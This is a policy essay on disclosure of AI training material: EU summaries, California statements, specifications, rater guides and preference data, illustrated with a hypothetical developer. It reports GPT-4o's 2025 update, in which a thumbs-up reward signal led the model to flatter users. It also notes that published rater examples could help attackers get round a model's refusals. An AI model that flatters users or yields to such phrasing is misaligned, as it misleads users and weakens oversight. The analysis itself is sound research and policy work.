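In China, disclosure is designed to give officials control. A company submits its labelling rules, officials compare them with a list of unacceptable content, and the company makes any changes they ask for. To avoid a rejection, Larkmoor could read the standards and rewrite its four pages before submitting them.

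An American vendor can refuse to change its model and sell it to other customers instead. But a valuable contract still creates pressure to change it, which could affect people who have nothing to do with the government. Suppose Larkmoor added the human cause of climate change to its list of contested topics to please a federal buyer. If it retrained its only model, every user would get the new answers. It could limit the effect by giving the agency a separate system prompt, which would be far cheaper than training a second model.

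Governments can also put pressure on a model's values without seeing any training documents. Chinese officials test chatbots' answers, and GSA has reserved the right to do the same. In early 2026 the Trump administration ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's Claude because of a dispute with the Department of War over limits on its use, according to ExecutiveGov, and GSA ended its agreement with the company. The two sides disagreed openly about those limits, so the government could object to them without seeing a rater guide.

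The objection is therefore strongest when officials have both the documents and a political standard to judge them by. The EU's AI Office can also obtain training documentation in confidence, but the AI Act gives it no list of acceptable political views. In the United States, a law that imposed such a list on every chatbot would face much stricter constitutional limits than a purchasing condition does.

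Disclosure does make political pressure more precise. A test might show that Larkmoor's chatbot treats climate science as settled, but the guide shows officials which line to change. If only the company and the government can read that line, users may notice that the chatbot's answers have changed without learning that an official asked for the change. The executive order's exception for judgements that users can readily find out about would offer some protection, but only if vendors met it by publishing the relevant rules.

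## What developers have published

Large developers were slow to publish the Summaries that the AI Act requires. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duty took effect, and Google launched Gemini 3 that November. Both companies published only brief descriptions of their training data in the models' documentation, as they had before the law, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*.

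In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz looked for Summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI and found none (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). Google and OpenAI told Euractiv that month that they were still working out what the law required. The researchers then searched more widely and found four Summaries from smaller developers. They also included a document that Microsoft had posted with its Phi-4 model because it resembled the European Commission's form, although Microsoft hadn't called it a Summary.

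The researchers split the form into 242 checks to grade the five documents, with 28 checks on synthetic data and other sources. Each check earned no mark, half a mark or a full mark, weighted by importance. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness made up a transparency score, and accessibility and comprehension made up a usefulness score. One researcher scored each document, and a second reviewed the scores with the first. They recorded no disagreements, but the second researcher didn't score the documents independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the scores are reliable.

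| Document | Transparency | Usefulness | Transparency on synthetic and other data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | 92.9% | 97.1% | 100% |
| Bielik v3 (SpeakLeash) | 88.0% | 71.1% | 100% |
| Bria 3.2 (Bria AI) | 87.0% | 94.7% | 100% |
| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | 82.5% | 86.0% | 60% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 33.3% | 24.5% | 8.9% |

Microsoft left out whole sections. When asked whether it had used public data to train the model, it replied that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Hugging Face lost marks on synthetic data partly because it omitted the field for models on the market and put the information in the next field.

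A Summary can score highly while revealing little about a model's values. The checks follow the form, which has no question about what raters were told, so a company can score 100% on synthetic and other data without describing any preferences. The researchers also didn't penalise developers for omitting details that didn't apply to their models. Bria AI, for example, had relatively little to disclose because it trained its model only on licensed data.

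The big developers have since published Summaries. By early December 2026, the same team had found 80 and graded 64, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*. Every graded Summary from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI received a C or C+ for transparency and a C or D+ for usefulness. Small developers of open models, such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative, received the best grades.

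The team also lists 46 models that it thinks need a Summary but for which it couldn't find one. It calls this analysis preliminary. The number may be too high, because the list includes "Gemini Flash 3.1 Lite", apparently one of the models that Google covers in its Summary for the Gemini 3 Pro family.

### What five large developers wrote about their raters

The Summaries from the five largest American chatbot developers are short. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) has seven pages. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, and Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) have eight each. SpacexAI's (formerly xAI's) *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) has six. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) covers its Muse Spark model.

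| Developer | Mention of preference data | Models named as sources of synthetic data (section 2.5) | Other sources of data (section 2.6) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | None | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 | 40 words on data created by OpenAI, its vendors and "experienced professionals" |
| Anthropic | "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" | None | 11 words on "acquired physical texts" |
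| Google | "human-preference data" | The Gemini 3 family | 35 words on data from its business operations or "directly from its workforce" |
| SpacexAI | None | Grok 4.3 | 41 words on data from third parties, "employees and tutors" |
| Meta | None, though it lists "ratings" among its ways of curating data | None | "No" |

Anthropic and Google both confirm that they used preference data in section 1.3 of the form, which covers the data's general characteristics. Neither says how many comparisons it used, what subjects they covered or which countries the raters came from. OpenAI's Summary doesn't make clear whether anyone compared pairs of its model's answers. Its one example in section 2.6 is data that professionals made to represent "real-world knowledge work", which sounds more like sample tasks than ratings.

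The European Commission's examples for section 2.6 include datasets that people labelled for the provider, but Anthropic's answer there surprisingly mentions none. Its sentence on physical texts presumably refers to scanned books. Yet Anthropic's notice on model training says that human reviewers evaluate several responses to the same prompt, and Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists human annotation among the company's sources of data. Anthropic may have counted its raters' work as private datasets from third parties, which it describes as "covering diverse domains and content types". The form lets a provider choose the most relevant category, but a reader can't tell from the completed form where Anthropic reported the ratings, or whether it reported them at all.

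Meta's "No" raises the same problem. Elsewhere in the Summary, the company writes that "external vendor networks and Meta personnel" curated and enriched its data. It repeats that sentence for text, images and video, audio, and private datasets from third parties. Meta may therefore have counted the vendors' work as private third-party data, but that wouldn't explain where it counted the work of its own staff.

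Users can act as raters too. OpenAI says it trained Astra on interactions with products such as ChatGPT and Codex, but doesn't say whether these include users' choices between answers. Anthropic may train on a chat if the user sends feedback, for instance with the thumbs buttons. It may also use data from employees who try out internal versions of its models. Neither company says whether a thumbs-down on a political answer makes such answers less likely.

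### What they wrote about AI judges

None of the five developers mentions an AI model judging answers. Meta comes closest to describing how AI-written data could shape a model's behaviour. It used AI models, which it doesn't name, to generate "ideal responses". Someone at Meta must have decided, at least roughly, what made a response ideal, but the company doesn't explain this. On synthetic and other data, AI Accountability Lab's *Muse Spark* gives the company 15.79% for transparency and 0% for usefulness.

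Anthropic attributes its synthetic data to "speech to text models, large language models (LLM), and vision-language models (VLM)". It adds that some of the data came from its own unreleased models, which implies that the rest came from models on the market. Providers have to name models on the market, so the missing names look like a failure to complete the form rather than a gap in the form. AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* also criticises the omission.

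OpenAI and SpacexAI name some models, but both describe the purposes of their other, unnamed models in the same 42 words, which include generating examples for "instruction following, reasoning, coding, multimodal understanding, safety, and evaluation". "Safety" could cover anything from refusing to help with weapons to avoiding political opinions. Because both companies use the same description, it can't show how the values behind ChatGPT and Grok differ.

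A model's name is also not always enough to trace synthetic data to its source. OpenAI doesn't specify which version of GPT-5.6 it used to produce synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra. The AI Accountability Lab lists a Summary for one version, Luna, but couldn't find one for Sol or Terra.

### What happens when a model changes

Grok 4.6 is a good test of how much a Summary reveals about post-training, because SpacexAI made it by training Grok 4.5 further. The rules allowed the company to publish a short Summary covering only the new data, but it instead updated the Grok 4.5 document and described the new stage in two sentences. It wrote that it did "additional post-training and fine-tuning" and that the data included anonymised records from Cursor, a coding tool, but not whether it changed how Grok answers political questions.

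SpacexAI also covered both models in one document, so the 3% threshold for naming public datasets was still measured against the whole training set of more than 10 trillion tokens of text. A small public preference dataset used only for Grok 4.6 would have been well below that threshold.

Google's single Summary covers even more models. It applies to Gemini 3 Pro and seven later models, up to Gemini 3.5 Flash, and refers readers to the model cards for details of each. Google could have rewritten its rater guidelines for each model without changing the Summary. The Summary dates from July 2026, at least seven months after Gemini 3 Pro went on sale in the EU.

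OpenAI publishes more separate Summaries, but they are very similar. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) describes the overall training data in almost the same words as the one for Astra. The GPT-5.5 Summary is dated 29 July and labelled "v1", but AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026) records a Summary dated 26 June. Someone who saw only the July document would have no reason to think an earlier one existed.

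### The California statements

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* addresses AB 2013's twelve topics for all of the company's systems together in about 270 words. It refers to raters only as "human trainers and researchers" who "provide or generate" information.

OpenAI doesn't describe any labels, although the Act covers the types of labels used. It says the purpose of its data is to help its systems "better understand human language and the world". That reasonably describes what a model learns from web pages, but not what it learns from comparisons. OpenAI also says it processes data to improve "performance and accuracy", which is broad enough that it could have discarded the work of partisan raters without mentioning it. These answers give about as little detail as the thin ones Larkmoor could give.

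Meta has a longer page that follows the Act's topics without naming the Act. Meta describes most of its data as unlabelled and says that labels might show "sentiment, topic, safety, relevance, image captions or human ratings". It discloses more than OpenAI by mentioning human ratings. Meta also uses synthetic data to label existing data, and those labels could include an AI judge's verdicts.

Meta writes on the page that public content from its products helps its models behave in a way "aligned with people's expectations". A reader might conclude that Facebook and Instagram posts taught the models how to behave. Meta doesn't explain whose expectations it means, or what part its raters played.

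Anthropic's statement is more detailed than OpenAI's. The law firm Goodwin compares the two in *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) and finds that Anthropic adds context on each topic but that neither company identifies specific datasets. Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, reports that Anthropic lists four types of data: text, images, human preference data, and safety and adversarial data. Anthropic's statement also mentions "data labeling services", which the company's Summary for Claude Opus 5 does not.

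Johnston ran Anthropic's statement through an AI-text detector, which classified the whole document as AI-generated. Even if that is right, the statement could still be accurate, so his objections to its content matter more. He considers Anthropic's figure of "billions of tokens" for its datasets far too low. The company's own EU Summary supports him, at least for Claude Opus 5, for which Anthropic reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text. Johnston also points out that Anthropic left out the books it bought and scanned, which the EU Summary probably covers under "acquired physical texts". A reader therefore learns more from both documents than from either government's form alone.

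Johnston still thinks Anthropic's statement may be the best of its kind, and he finds xAI's about as vague as OpenAI's. By mid-January 2026, Goodwin had seen statements only from OpenAI and Anthropic. If Google has published one, it is hard to find.

### Specifications that companies publish voluntarily

None of the five Summaries mentions a specification, even though OpenAI and Anthropic have put theirs online. These legally required documents therefore don't direct readers to the ones that explain how the models are supposed to behave.

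OpenAI's Model Spec covers the models behind its products and API. When OpenAI published the first version in 2024, it said it intended to use it as guidance for researchers and the people who rate answers. The document is therefore partly a guide for raters, and its default of political neutrality is public. But OpenAI leaves some internal policy distinctions out of it. If those include a list of contested topics like Larkmoor's, the public can't see it.

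Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026 and said it uses the document at several stages of training. Claude uses the constitution to produce synthetic data, including sample conversations and rankings of possible responses (a form of AI feedback). In the EU Summary's section for such data, Anthropic mentioned only "large language models" and similar categories. The company disclosed more about its AI feedback in a voluntary announcement than in the legally required Summary.

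On a page about personal data, Anthropic quotes a principle from an older constitution that shows what a judge model's instructions can look like. It reads, "Please choose the response that is most respectful of everyone’s privacy". Larkmoor could give its own judge model the same instruction with "politically neutral" in place of "respectful of everyone’s privacy". If Larkmoor published that line, the public would learn more about its chatbot's politics from it than from the company's Summary.

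Publishing a specification also lets outsiders interpret a company's test results. In its report on Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says the model is the first to criticise the constitution's rule that it must follow hard constraints even when it considers them unethical. Readers can look up the rule and decide whether they agree with the criticism.

Anthropic wrote the January constitution for its mainline, generally available models, and said that some models trained for specialised uses didn't fully fit it, so readers can't assume that every version of Claude follows the public text. If Larkmoor published its specification with the same exception and then trained a separate model for a government customer, that model could have a different rule on political questions without contradicting what the company had published.

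### Rater guidelines and preference data

None of the five Summaries contains rater guidelines or a link to them. In its notice on model training, Anthropic lists criteria for its reviewers "such as quality, helpfulness, safety, and accuracy". Almost any developer could use this list, and Larkmoor's raters couldn't tell from it which of the two answers on immigration to prefer.

OpenAI was more open in 2022, when it released labelling instructions with its research on InstructGPT. Outsiders know from them how the company told raters to rank helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. But the instructions are for a model that predates ChatGPT, and outsiders can't use them to explain how GPT-6 Astra treats a political question.

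More recent instructions have become public through leaks. In 2025 the press obtained a list of trusted and banned websites that Surge AI, a data-labelling company, had drawn up for people working on Claude's training. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* reports that Surge AI took the document offline, and that Anthropic said it had not known about the list, which Surge AI had reportedly created independently. Scale AI, another large labelling company, had a similar leak in earlier years.

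If Anthropic's account is right, a developer may not know all the instructions its raters follow. A list of trusted sources can affect a model's politics, for instance if raters must check claims about immigration against one newspaper and are not allowed to use another. A law that required Larkmoor to publish its own rater guide would not reach such a list unless it also covered vendors. OpenAI and Meta both mention vendors in their Summaries, so the gap could also matter for companies other than Anthropic.

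The five Summaries don't link to the developers' current preference data either. In 2022, Anthropic released about 170,000 human comparisons from its early research on helpful and harmless assistants. Like the InstructGPT instructions, these comparisons come from training done before the company's current models.

Some developers of open models publish much more. In 2024 the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, released its Tülu 3 models with their post-training data, including the preference pairs, and the code it had used. A researcher could search those pairs for questions about immigration or abortion, read both answers, and count how often the answer that took a side was preferred. Nobody outside Larkmoor could run the same check on its 500,000 comparisons.

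## Arguments for and against compulsory publication

Outsiders can read Tülu 3's preference pairs only because a non-profit chose to release them. A law could require every large developer to publish its preference pairs, or only its specification or rater guide. The public benefit would depend on what each kind of material lets people check.

Suppose a user asks Larkmoor's chatbot whether to cut immigration, and the chatbot argues for cutting it. Anyone with the specification could tell that the company hadn't intended this. They would need the rater guide to find out whether Larkmoor had explained its rule badly or left immigration off the list of contested topics. If the guide was clear, they would need the comparisons to see whether raters had ignored the guide and rewarded persuasive answers.

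### How GPT-4o came to flatter its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. After the update, the model behaved in a way that OpenAI's published specification discouraged. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

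OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, which measure things such as whether an answer is correct, safe and consistent with the Model Spec, and whether users like it. For this update, the company added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

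An invented example shows how much the weights matter. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If w is the share of the total that comes from thumbs, then

total score = (1 − w) × main score + w × thumbs score

When w is 20%, the frank answer scores higher than the flattering one, 0.72 to 0.66. When w is 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.64. The ranking switches at about 29%, even though the specification, the rater guide and the ratings all stay the same.

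OpenAI's tests before the launch mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. The company had no test for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later said this was the wrong call. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

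Because the Model Spec was public, outsiders could tell that the flattery was unintended, but they couldn't have predicted it from the document. Rater guidelines wouldn't have helped much with the new signal either, since users press the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons without instructions. The thumbs data might have shown that users preferred agreeable answers, but a law that defined preference data as comparisons wouldn't cover it, because each thumbs-down rates only one answer. Such a law also wouldn't cover the weights, which are not part of any of the three kinds of material.

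OpenAI had all this information and still released the update, so an outsider with the same files might not have spotted the problem. But people would at least have known there was something to look for. The company had expected the change to be subtle and didn't announce it in advance. It later admitted that its release notes had too little detail.

### Testing models against a specification

A specification can also leave a model's behaviour unsettled even when training goes as planned. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such gaps on a large scale in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. Several of them work at Anthropic, which competes with the company whose specification they tested.

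Researchers started from 3,307 values that Claude models express in real conversations and drew 150,000 random pairs. AI models then wrote requests in which the two values conflict, along with versions in which the user favors one of the values. In one request, an employee wants a paragraph promising the board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. This produced more than 410,000 usable scenarios, and the researchers selected a varied set of about 300,000.

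Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered each request. Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale for each value, from 0 for an answer that strongly opposes it to 6 for one that strongly favours it, and the researchers used the scales to score the answers automatically. They measured disagreement as

D = the larger of the standard deviations of the models' scores on the two values

and counted it as high from 1.5 upwards, which guarantees that at least two models are 3 or more points apart. The models diverged substantially in more than 70,000 scenarios.

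OpenAI's five models shared a specification, so Zhang and colleagues also checked the models' answers against it. Three AI judges read the whole Model Spec and voted on whether each answer complied. The judges found a problem with all five answers in 1.1% of 1,000 random scenarios, and in 5.1% of scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. In a separate comparison, the rates were 0.7% for low-disagreement scenarios and 9.7% for high-disagreement ones.

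Zhang and colleagues interpret these cases as signs of a faulty specification, because if five quite different answers all fail, perhaps no answer could pass. That is plausible, but the models may all have been wrong. In one case a user wanted an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, and all five models refused. The researchers count the refusals as violations of OpenAI's rule that no topic is off limits, but someone else might think the models were right and the rule needs an exception.

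The judges often disagreed too. Any two of them reached the same verdict 68% to 77% of the time, and their overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, they disagreed about an answer that gave a parent the science curriculum they had asked for, without evolution or climate change. OpenAI's o3 accepted the answer because it contained nothing false, but Claude 4 Sonnet judged that leaving out well-established theories was itself inaccurate.

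These scenarios are much harder than ordinary requests, and AI models wrote them, answered them and judged the answers, so the percentages are a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT breaks its rules in daily use. But the test of compliance was possible only because OpenAI had published its rules.

### Finding the values in preference data

Preference data can be just as revealing. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to describe what raters reward without deciding in advance what to look for, and applies it to seven public datasets.

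Their method first turns the text of each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one answer's list from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, breaks the difference down into 32 features, of which about four apply to a typical pair. A language model looks at examples and describes each feature in words, such as "refuses user's request". Finally, the researchers estimate how each feature affects raters' choices with the formula

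P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × feature + c × difference in length))

where a positive b means that raters tend to choose answers with more of the feature. Including length keeps a preference for long answers from looking like a preference for something else.

One of the datasets, PRISM, consists largely of conversations about values and controversial subjects. A neutral, formal tone raised an answer's chance of winning by 9 percentage points, and asserting a definite opinion lowered it by 8. Declining to give any personal opinion on a controversial topic lowered it by 14. If Larkmoor's comparisons had the same pattern, they would teach its chatbot to lay out both sides of the immigration debate but not to say "I can't discuss that". Larkmoor's specification only tells the chatbot not to volunteer a view, so a reader couldn't tell from it which of these two responses to expect.

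Datasets can also contradict one another, so a developer that mixes them can give its model conflicting lessons. On LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 points, often because users preferred toxic content. In the comparisons that Anthropic released in 2022, however, raters tended to reject answers that went along with violent or illegal requests.

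When Movva and colleagues reversed the verdict in 1,000 LMArena comparisons, a small reward model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Random guessing would have scored 25%. A company could make the same change without editing its specification or rater guide.

Instructions to raters don't determine the data either. Raters for PRISM and another dataset, Community Alignment, received the same instruction to start conversations about values. The paired answers in PRISM often differed in whether they engaged with a subject such as abortion at all, while those in Community Alignment differed more in content, such as whether they discussed social justice. Movva and colleagues attribute this difference to how the projects generated the answers. If both answers in every pair are neutral, raters can't express a preference for neutrality, whatever their instructions are.

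In Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points. This is weak evidence of hostility to environmentalism, because three-quarters of the raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, and sustainability mostly had nothing to do with the question. The 32 features also capture only about two-thirds of the improvement over chance that a reward model achieves on the same data.

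Other researchers are working on similar tools. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) turns preference data into short written principles, and *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes ways to express and edit a preference model's inferences in ordinary language. If such methods improve, publishing preference data will become more useful to outsiders.

### The case for a duty to publish

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, disagreed about California's SB 1047 but agreed that companies should publish their specifications. In *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2024), they give three reasons. Users could tell whether a behaviour was intended, and researchers could learn from the unintended cases. People would notice and fix problems sooner, as they do with open-source code. Most importantly,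 they argue, people deserve to know what principles powerful AI systems learn to follow "as a matter of basic democratic rights".

The democratic argument for publication is that people can object to a choice only if they know someone made it. A citizen who thinks gun control shouldn't be on Larkmoor's list of contested topics can't say so, because the list is secret. Publication would let that citizen criticize the list, though not vote on it, and customers could consider it when choosing a chatbot.

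The case for compulsory publication is stronger for chatbots than for newspapers, which also influence politics but don't have to publish their style guides. A newspaper's readers all see the same articles, so critics can point to a slanted one. A chatbot's answers are private and each user sees only a few of them, so critics would need thousands of test questions to discover a pattern that one line of the rater guide would reveal.

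Ball and Kokotajlo would accept regulation, voluntary commitments or industry standards. The case for compulsion is that companies can withdraw or cut back what they publish voluntarily. OpenAI, for example, could take down its Model Spec at any time. A legal duty would also cover companies such as Larkmoor that have never published anything.

### Bills and draft laws

Three American proposals mention specifications directly, but they differ in what companies would have to publish and why they would comply.

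| Proposal | Specification | Rater guidelines | Preference data | Reason to comply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RISE Act (Senate bill, June 2025) | Published, with the system prompt | Published | Only a description of data sources | Immunity from some lawsuits |
| Ball's draft statute (2025) | Published, with an archive of old versions | Only an account of how the specification guides training | Not mentioned | Enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission |
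| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (House bill, March 2026) | A description of efforts to follow it, possibly optional | Not mentioned | Only a summary of training data | Enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission |

The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, goes furthest. Its definition of a model specification includes any constitution used in training and the "instructions, rubrics, or other guidance provided to human raters". The bill wouldn't compel developers to publish, but those that did would get immunity from civil liability for errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products, unless the developer was reckless or committed wilful misconduct. The office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, the bill's sponsor, says disclosure would help these professionals choose their tools. Larkmoor might publish its 60-page specification and 120-page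 guide if many lawyers used its chatbot, but a company that made a companion app for lonely teenagers would have no reason to. The bill was still in committee in mid-2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview*.

A year after his article with Kokotajlo, Ball wrote a draft statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*. It would require developers of language models for children to publish a specification, along with developers that have at least 25 million monthly American users if minors might use their products. The specification would have to cover how the model handles sensitive topics by default and which instructions take priority. Developers would have to list the changes in each new version and give reasons for them, so if Larkmoor reversed its rule on political questions, it would have to explain why. The draft would also stop states,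 for three years, from imposing certain new duties on developers, including some kinds of disclosure.

The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*, a bipartisan House bill, would have the Federal Trade Commission set disclosure rules. Companies would describe their efforts to align a model with a federal risk framework, a similar technical standard, or their own specification. Because the bill joins these options with "or", Larkmoor could argue that describing its use of the federal framework was enough. Even if the Commission asked about the specification, Larkmoor could describe its efforts to follow it without disclosing the rule on contested questions.

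Other federal proposals stay closer to the state laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the transparency reports the draft Great American AI Act would require largely match those required by state laws, so they would probably reveal as little about a model's politics.

### Help for attackers and competitors

Publishing a rater guide could help people get around a model's refusals. The ten pages on weapons in Larkmoor's guide probably include examples of questions the chatbot should answer and similar ones it should refuse, and an attacker could use them to phrase a request. Ball and Kokotajlo's comparison with open-source code is weak here because a programmer can often fix a flaw in code with a small patch, whereas retraining a model can cause new problems.

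The usual solution is to let companies redact dangerous passages, but two of the bills permit too few redactions. The RISE Act allows them only for trade secrets unrelated to safety, so Larkmoor would have to publish its pages on weapons or give up the immunity. The House bill allows them for security and public safety but not for trade secrets. Ball's draft allows redactions for both reasons, as long as the company explains each one and keeps the full text for five years.

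The risk hardly applies to the four pages on contested topics. Someone who knew that Larkmoor counts immigration as contested could perhaps word a request to get a one-sided essay, but the chatbot already writes such essays for anyone who asks it to argue one side.

Companies also worry that publication would help their competitors. This is a strong objection to publishing preference data, because a rival could train its own reward model on Larkmoor's 500,000 comparisons without paying for any of them. The objection is weaker for the rater guide, since a rival that copied it would still have to hire raters. OpenAI and Anthropic publish their specifications and remain among the leading developers, so publishing a specification evidently doesn't ruin a company. But they chose what to include, so their experience is little evidence of how much publishing a complete guide would harm a company.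 If the duty applied to every large developer, Larkmoor could at least read its competitors' guides in return.

### Privacy, documents for show, and volume

Preference data can reveal information about the people who produced it. The Community Alignment dataset gives each rater an ID, and Movva and colleagues used up to 16 conversations per rater to improve their predictions of that rater's other choices. They did this only for a harmless preference, whether raters liked paragraphs or lists, but they also found preferences that varied with raters' country, gender and politics. If a contractor had judged hundreds of answers about abortion, someone might be able to guess their views from those judgments, even without a name attached.

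Larkmoor could remove the IDs, but then nobody could check whether a handful of raters had caused a slant. Comparisons by app users are more sensitive, since a prompt may mention an illness or name an employer. These are good reasons not to publish the raw data, but they don't apply to rater guidelines, which contain no personal information unless a company copies real conversations into its examples.

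Another objection is that companies would write specifications for show. Larkmoor could publish an admirable document and train its chatbot on something else. The threat of penalties might also make it write vaguely, as SB 53 already encourages companies to do in their safety frameworks. Minimum contents like those in Ball's draft would help a little, and so would his archive of old versions, because critics could see when a clear rule became a vague one. Under his draft and the House bill, the Federal Trade Commission could also act against a company that failed to publish what the law required.

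It would be harder to prove that a company had ignored its own specification. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, even judges with the full text disagreed about roughly three answers in ten, so Larkmoor could defend most individual answers. Critics would have a better case if they could compare the specification with the rater guide and the ratings.

Another objection is that there would be too much material to read. At one minute per comparison, reading all 500,000 would take more than 8,300 hours, or about four years of full-time work. Few citizens would finish the 120-page guide either. But a journalist could search it for "immigration" in seconds and report the results. Software like Movva and colleagues' could summarise the comparisons, provided that someone then read enough of them to avoid mistakes like the one about sustainability. The amount of material is a good reason to require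 searchable text and an index rather than to allow secrecy.

### Options short of full publication

A legislature could give auditors access to everything while keeping the files private. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for rigorous outside assessment of leading companies' safety and security practices. An auditor with a wider mandate could also examine what publication would miss, such as the weights of the reward signals and the instructions that labelling companies give their own staff.

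Current practice falls well short of this. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time. *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, must justify every piece of information before they publish it. Congress is also considering narrow audits. Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), licensed organisations would assess how large developers manage catastrophic risk, so the audits wouldn't cover Larkmoor's rule on political questions.

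Even a well-informed auditor could only confirm that Larkmoor follows its list of contested topics. Whether climate change belongs on that list is a political question, which an auditor is no more entitled to answer than anyone else.

Requiring companies to publish rater guidelines without the data would open that question to public debate. It would avoid most of the privacy problems and much of the commercial harm. But readers would have to trust that raters followed the guidelines, and they would learn nothing about feedback such as ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which users give without guidelines.

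A random sample of contested cases could fill part of that gap. Suppose an auditor picks 400 of Larkmoor's comparisons on contested topics in which one answer takes a side and the other doesn't, and finds that raters chose the neutral answer in 280 of them, or 70%. The margin of error, at the usual 95% confidence level, is

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 400) ≈ 4.5 percentage points

so the true share is probably between about 65% and 75%. The auditor could publish the result with a few dozen examples, after removing personal details. Larkmoor must not pick the cases itself, or it would choose the ones that make it look good.

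Combining these options would work better than publishing everything. Larkmoor would publish its specification and the parts of its guide on contested questions, an auditor would publish the sample, and the pages on weapons would go only to auditors and regulators. In the United States, a duty to publish the political pages would face the constitutional objections that xAI and X have raised against other disclosure laws. Offering companies a benefit for publishing, as the RISE Act does, might be easier to defend in court, but those with the most to hide could decline it.
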